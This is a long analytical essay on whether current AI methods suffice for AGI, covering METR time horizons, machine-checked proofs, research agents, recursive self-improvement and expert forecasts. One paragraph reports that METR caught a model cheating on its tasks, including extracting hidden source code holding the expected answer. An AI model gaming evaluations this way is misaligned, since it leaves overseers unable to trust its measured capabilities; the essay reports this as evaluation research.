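On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 has a 27% chance of success on an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. GPT-5's success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed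 every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table combines that series with METR's later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
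| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised recent horizon values by up to a fifth, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures are somewhat too high. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At 80% reliability the horizon of Mythos Preview was about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

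The steady doubling of METR's time horizons is some of the best evidence for gradualness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times, and no variation moved the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

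In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results give little information about where its success would start to fall. Cheating can also affect the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication.

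Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

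### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems have advanced most in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in between Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. But the corrections can account for only a small part of the rise.

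AI systems then moved from problems with known answers to famous open ones. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reported that OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone but wrote only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". It noted that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the mathematicians who worked with the models.

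On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean program, but no conventional paper. The program was about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in full.

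Lean can check such a proof. A small part of the software, called the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The remaining danger is that a program proves a subtly easier statement than the intended one.

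Independent reviewers checked for both kinds of error within two days. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people recompiled the program without finding an error. The Lean community and the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, confirmed that the statement matched the library's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately found that all 175,187 modules passed the kernel and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the two communities' "full confidence" in the proof. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

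The checks establish that the proof is correct, but not how much of it was Claude's work. The main evidence on that comes from Alpöge, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the announcement came just as the company was entering the stock market. Mathematicians also couldn't say at once how many new ideas the proof contains. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude a few days later to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make that question easier to answer.

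Even on a cautious reading, the results count against the 2021 claim that machine learning only solves easy problems. But mathematics is also the subject best suited to these methods. Lean can check millions of attempts without human help, which is what reinforcement learning needs. The system also receives a fully stated question, which Riemann had already recognized as worth asking.

### From solved tasks to finished work

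Results are weaker when nobody can state the task so exactly. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents (models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools) research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on a rival version of their own work, but the agents clearly didn't fail because they couldn't write code.

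A similar gap appears across the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A simple model shows how both figures can be right. If writing code takes a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part *k* times as fast, the number of releases grows by a factor of

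$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With *k* = 2.8, a 30% rise implies that *s* is about 0.36. Even instant coding would then raise releases by at most 56%, because deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing it would take as long as before.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on work in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's estimates, and the other two come from fitting a curve like METR's to them.

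| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied lengths are rough, because only two points determine each curve and the 80% values lie far below two hours. They suggest that the agents could sometimes do much longer tasks than before, while the tasks they could do reliably hardly got longer. Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, also arrives at 16 minutes for 80% success. He finds nine minutes for Google.

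Naam's main point is that these numbers fall far short of the test results. Estimates from benchmark scores give current models an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one he finds at Google. METR's own explanation accounts for part of the gap. Its tasks come with clear instructions, a computer scores them, and the people who set the human times were new to the material, like freelancers on their first day. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real projects could plausibly explain. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

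But OpenAI's figures may understate progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

### Learning on the job, and working with hands

Language models are weakest at learning on the job, which is largely why experienced workers are faster than new ones. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it picks up during a task lasts only while the record stays in its prompt or in notes that its software has saved. An accountant in her third year knows which supplier always sends invoices late and which of the chief executive's questions matter. An agent doing its thousandth task for the same firm has only the saved notes from earlier tasks, if there are any.

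Further training could put new experience into the weights, but it can also damage existing abilities. The model that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate maths solutions got much worse at following instructions. Saved notes avoid this problem and work well for facts, but a beginner learns less about negotiation from a page of advice than from a hundred negotiations. METR's time horizon doesn't measure whether a model can carry over what it learns from one task to the next, because every task starts afresh. GPT-5 can therefore have a horizon of several hours despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

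Physical work is another gap. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and to operating a computer. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Robots have no source of training data comparable to the web's enormous supply of text, which people wrote for other purposes. They also practise in real time and break things, while a program can attempt a proof thousands of times overnight. The gap in physical work counts only partly against AGI as defined here, which concerns cognitive tasks. But nurses and electricians reason while working with their hands, and it's hard to say where the cognitive part of their jobs ends.

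### Two readings of jaggedness

Researchers use the term jaggedness for this pattern, in which systems do very well on some tasks but fail at others that people find no harder. The gaps may be unrelated and close one by one. Several have already closed, including pronoun puzzles, carrying digits in addition and the games in ARC-AGI-3. Alternatively, the failures may all come from one or two missing abilities, in which case fixing particular failures would not remove their cause, and new ones would appear.

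If the second reading is right, the remaining failures should have something in common, and to some extent they do. METR's staff rejected the tests that models designed, and researchers rejected the papers that agents produced. In both cases the model had to judge what was worth doing. OpenAI's researchers likewise told the company that they were still better than its agents at judging which directions were promising, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

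OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits less well with the idea that poor judgement is the whole problem. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. They did worst, at 25%, on code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If poor judgement were the whole problem, agents should do worse at communication than at programming, but they did better. One possible explanation is that the programming tasks sit inside a huge private codebase that engineers get to know over months, in which case the missing ability would be lasting learning. Another is that people accept a passable summary more readily than a passable program. Because OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate,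 the figures can't show which explanation is right.

The first reading is less encouraging about human-level general intelligence than it seems, because it is close to Epoch's "contingent" world, where progress can look smooth without any model getting better at learning new work. Jobs change and new ones keep appearing, so a model in that world would still need its developers to close each new gap.

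### AI research as a bridge

Optimists can argue that a system excellent at programming and mathematics but mediocre elsewhere might do AI research well enough to find whatever present methods lack, such as a way to learn on the job. Progress could then speed up sharply. Larson allows for a later discovery of this kind, and he never required that a person make it. In that case, the sufficiency claim would be true in the sense that today's systems are enough to get to AGI, even though enlarging them would not produce it.

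Whether such a process takes off depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. If each round of improvement makes research *r* times as fast, but the next round needs *d* times as much research because the easy ideas have gone, then each round takes *d*/*r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, successive rounds take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7, and any number of them fit into four years. If *r* is 1.5 and *d* is 2, they take 12, 16 and 21 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research more with each round.

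The evidence on *r* comes mostly from the AI laboratories. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive. People are poor judges of such gains, though. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

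METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside audit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that they attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They saw no serious obstacle to another year of progress, but had little confidence in that finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that, on a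 naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of its own successors, may be less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could appear.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR needs the company's permission to do such work at all. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from a jump at Mythos, the pace has not changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

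There is also contrary evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He adds that part of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The economists' finding conflicts with METR's view of computing power, and the redactions make the dispute hard to resolve. The pace has changed much less at OpenAI, which also uses agents heavily. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's own version of Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

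The bridge argument has a further difficulty. METR's doubling concerns well-defined tasks, which models already do well, so it shows AI speeding up progress where progress was already fast. To find a method for lasting learning or better judgement, researchers would first need a good way to measure them. With a reliable score, the search becomes the kind of problem that agents are good at, but for now people would have to design the score. When METR asked models to do something similar in November, its staff found none of the proposed tests useful.

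## Expert judgement: what researchers expect and how forecasts have fared

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and still had little confidence in their view of the following year. Forecasts of AGI cover a much longer period, usually with less evidence. They are worth examining because people who build these systems know things about them that no benchmark measures, and some of their past forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

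### A question about sufficiency

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) came closest to asking directly whether current methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). It received 475 responses from the AAAI community. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

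The question doesn't specify a date. A researcher who expects a discovery in 2029 to lead to AGI in 2032 should answer "very unlikely", while one who expects plain scaling to get there in 2090 should answer "likely". The result is therefore no evidence that most researchers think AGI is far off. It also doesn't mean that they give scaling a 24% chance, because if every respondent had put the chance at 40%, all of them could honestly have ticked "unlikely".

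"Current AI approaches" is also vague. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when training models to reason by reinforcement learning was only months old, and respondents may have differed over whether to include it. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described the result as a judgement on neural networks alone, which is narrower. People who think language models need better memory would have answered "unlikely", as would people who think they need hand-written logic, but only the second group doubts that neural networks alone are enough.

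In the survey's section on reasoning, 62% of respondents estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit statements by fixed rules. But it is hard to say what would make a system half symbolic. When Claude writes a proof and Lean checks it, a neural network produces the proof and a symbolic program determines whether it is valid. Respondents who said 25% and those who said 75% could both cite this as support for their estimate.

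Two thirds of the respondents were academics and a fifth were students. People chose which themes to answer, and only 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied systems such as robots, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people. If only 150 people answered, chance alone would move the figure by about seven points either way, which would still leave a clear majority. A bigger worry is that people with strong doubts may have been keener to answer.

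### Questions about dates

Other surveys cover when AGI will arrive but not how. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at major AI conferences. It asks them for the year by which there is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools predictions from the public. The table gives their median answers.

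| Source | When asked | 50% year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | about 2033 | 7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | spring 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | 24 |

The last two rows are 17 years apart, although people answered within months of each other. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Metaculus needs a test that someone can check, and its version of AGI is easier to reach than most. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that beats a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's date also assumes that AGI comes at all. Its median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption is only about a 40% chance outright.

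The same group of people can give very different dates depending on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median was 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the two dates should be close. The size of the gap suggests that respondents did not have settled forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, attribute the gap to deployment, which respondents had been told to ignore.

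The AAAI result and the AI Impacts dates are compatible. If most researchers expect AGI around the 2040s and most doubt that scaling will produce it, the field expects new ideas. The two surveys reached different people, though, so nobody can say how many hold both opinions.

### Who holds which view

Among the heads of the large laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic most clearly believes that present methods are enough, or nearly enough, to reach human-level general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of a "scaling maximalist". Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and he expects models that are good at programming and research to help build their successors. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sam Altman of OpenAI defended scaling in June 2026, but he has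 also talked about finding a new architecture. These remarks may be compatible, since the transformer was once a new architecture and most people now count it as part of scaling.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long said that scaling should be pushed as far as possible and that one or two more breakthroughs may still be needed. Ilya Sutskever has moved in the same direction. A year after telling Reuters that the gains from pretraining had levelled off, he described the years since 2020 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. Both men expect to build on deep learning, but they think models mostly still need to learn better, by generalising from fewer examples and continuing to learn after release.

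Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a more specific addition. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, as Larson did, and argue that a single model trained on many different tasks must settle for a compromise between them. Their remedy is a team of specialised agents, with a router that sends each problem to the right one. In their simplified analysis the errors after *N* training examples shrink roughly as

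$$\text{single model: } N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad \text{team of } K \text{ specialists: } K\,N^{-1/d}$$

where *D* measures the complexity of all the tasks taken together and *d* that of the hardest single task. Suppose that *D* is 20, *d* is 5 and there are ten specialists. With a million examples the single model has the smaller error, 0.50 against 0.63. With a trillion, the team's error is 0.04 and the single model's is 0.25. So the promised advantage is real in the formula but arrives late. It also depends on a router that makes almost no mistakes, and on a single model that finds nothing in common between its tasks, which is not how large language models have behaved. And if the specialists are themselves language models, a scaling optimist could accept the whole proposal.

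Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and Gary Marcus think that language models are the wrong foundation, for different reasons. LeCun argues that a system that only predicts the next token has no model of the world or grounding in the senses, and cannot plan. He proposes a network that uses observations of the world to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out details such as the position of every leaf. Sutton's essay is the optimists' favourite text, but he said in a 2025 interview that language models imitate people and have no goals of their own. He wants agents that learn continually from the consequences of their actions. Marcus has argued for decades that networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

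Sarma and colleagues group LeCun and Marcus with everyone else who thinks that deep learning is part of the path to AGI but that scale alone is not enough. That is defensible for LeCun, whose proposed system is still a neural network that learns by gradual correction of its weights. Whether he thinks extending present methods would be enough depends on what counts as "extending" them. He thinks extending language models would not be enough, but if the term covers any network trained in this way, he and Amodei agree about the foundation and differ over what to train it on.

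### What would change their minds

Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the "capability crux", the question whose answer would most change people's forecasts. They divide it into whether the scaling laws will continue to hold and whether the abilities that scaling brings will ever amount to general intelligence.

People who expect a smooth path to human-level general intelligence point out that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that the models can do a wide range of tasks. They expect synthetic data to make up for any shortage of text. Doubters cite failures on problems unlike the training data, inconsistency over many steps, and an estimate that models will use up the good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that many sudden jumps in ability disappear under finer scoring. Doubters can use this finding against claims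 that abilities appear from nowhere, while the other camp can use it to suggest that progress is dependable.

Some doubters go further and hold that present systems lack the creativity to invent what they are missing. On this view, using these systems for AI research won't lead to AGI, because that would take a conceptual leap they can't make. The machine-written mathematics of late 2026 is some evidence against this view, but a proof answers a question someone has already posed, and inventing a new way of learning may require asking a new one.

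According to Sarma and colleagues, the most useful evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would look for gains on new kinds of problem, causal reasoning and long tasks, since both camps already expect scores on established benchmarks to rise. They wrote this in April 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The later jump in scores on that test is the kind of gain on new problems they were looking for, but a test with built-in scoring is still some way from the open-ended work they had in mind.

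Whether progress will be gradual is a separate dispute, and "gradual" is a misleading word here. In a 2018 essay Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, defined a slow take-off as one in which the world's output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. That means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%, followed by growth of 100%. Others expect AI research to speed itself up inside a laboratory and compress years of progress into months or weeks. A third group thinks hardware, data or the difficulty of the research will hold progress back for a decade or more, even after machines can do all of the research. Hardly any of these people expect ability to keep rising at the pace of the past few years.

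### How forecasts have fared

No forecast of AGI has come due, but forecasts of lesser achievements have. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. By the end of November 2026 there were two candidates, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, though the Clay Institute had accepted neither. If either counts as solved by AI, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the more optimistic one by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1.

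The timing makes the difference larger. Spread evenly over 15 years, an 81% chance is about 10% a year and a 30% chance about 2.4%. The event happened in little more than a year, which was over four times as likely on the optimists' figure, though even that figure gave it only about a 10% chance.

Forecasters also underestimated earlier progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, but the best score was 50%. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

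Forecasts for the arrival of AGI have moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 on Metaculus and from 2060 to 2042 between two AI Impacts surveys. A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to name an earlier year next time should name it now. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters responded too slowly to the evidence. Sarma and colleagues are reassured that several independent methods have moved the same way, but these methods are less independent than they look, because everyone watched the same models come out and most forecasters read one another's work.

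An older complaint is that people always place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. Three rows in the table fit this pattern. Sarma and colleagues list this "moving horizon" as a bias, but warn that the evidence for it is limited. It might not be a bias. Someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery with the same 3.4% chance of coming every year will always put the 50% point 20 years away, and can say "in 20 years" in both 2006 and 2026 without inconsistency. That answer is honest, but it reflects ignorance of how the problem will be solved.

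Individual predictions have failed on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones, and Hinton has conceded that he got the timing wrong. His mistake closely resembles the ones Bar-Hillel described. Networks became good at finding disease in scans, but that was a smaller part of the job than it seemed from outside.

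In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-3 had scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in 2020, and by 2024 several models had scored more than 86%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a later test that experts wrote to be very hard, scores rose from about 8% for o1 to 37% for Gemini 3 Pro. Marcus can fairly say that his complaints were about reliability and understanding, and some of them still hold. But a reader who took the title literally in 2022 would not have expected most of the field's important progress since then.

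In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". That period is close, and Anthropic says Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research, under supervision. This is much more than most people expected but well short of the forecast. Amodei's phrase "as early as 2026" is safer because it gives only an earliest date, which can hardly turn out wrong.

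### Interests and selection

Amodei and Altman run companies that need enormous sums of money, which investors supply partly because they believe such forecasts. Sarma and colleagues consider whether the spending is itself evidence, since the big technology firms planned to put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025 and would lose heavily if they were wrong. But they note that the firms spending the most are often those making the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims are not independent evidence, and that a firm may spend simply for fear that a rival will reach human-level AI first.

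The doubters have interests too. Sutskever and LeCun have both started companies based on the idea that the large laboratories are missing something. Academics, who made up most of AAAI's respondents, cannot afford to train the largest models and would be less needed if scale were enough. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, but they are a reason to give extra weight to statements against interest. The closest examples are Altman's remark about a new architecture and Sutskever's about pretraining, though Sutskever had left OpenAI by the time he made his.

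O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to surveys like AI Impacts'. They think it is a mistake to treat researchers as having privileged access to the future. They note that the sociology of technology predicts the most doubt among those closest to the work and more confidence among people one step away, as executives are. Their own survey, in the summer of 2024, drew 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents who named their greatest worry about AI, 5% said hype. The survey had a low response rate, the usual weakness of such surveys. They wrote to almost 100,000 authors, and only about one in 19 finished the questionnaire.

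The objection applies more strongly to predicted dates than to judgements about methods. People who train networks every day have seen how they fail, which is relevant to whether more of the same methods will be enough. But working closely with a technology does not guarantee accurate judgements about it. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.
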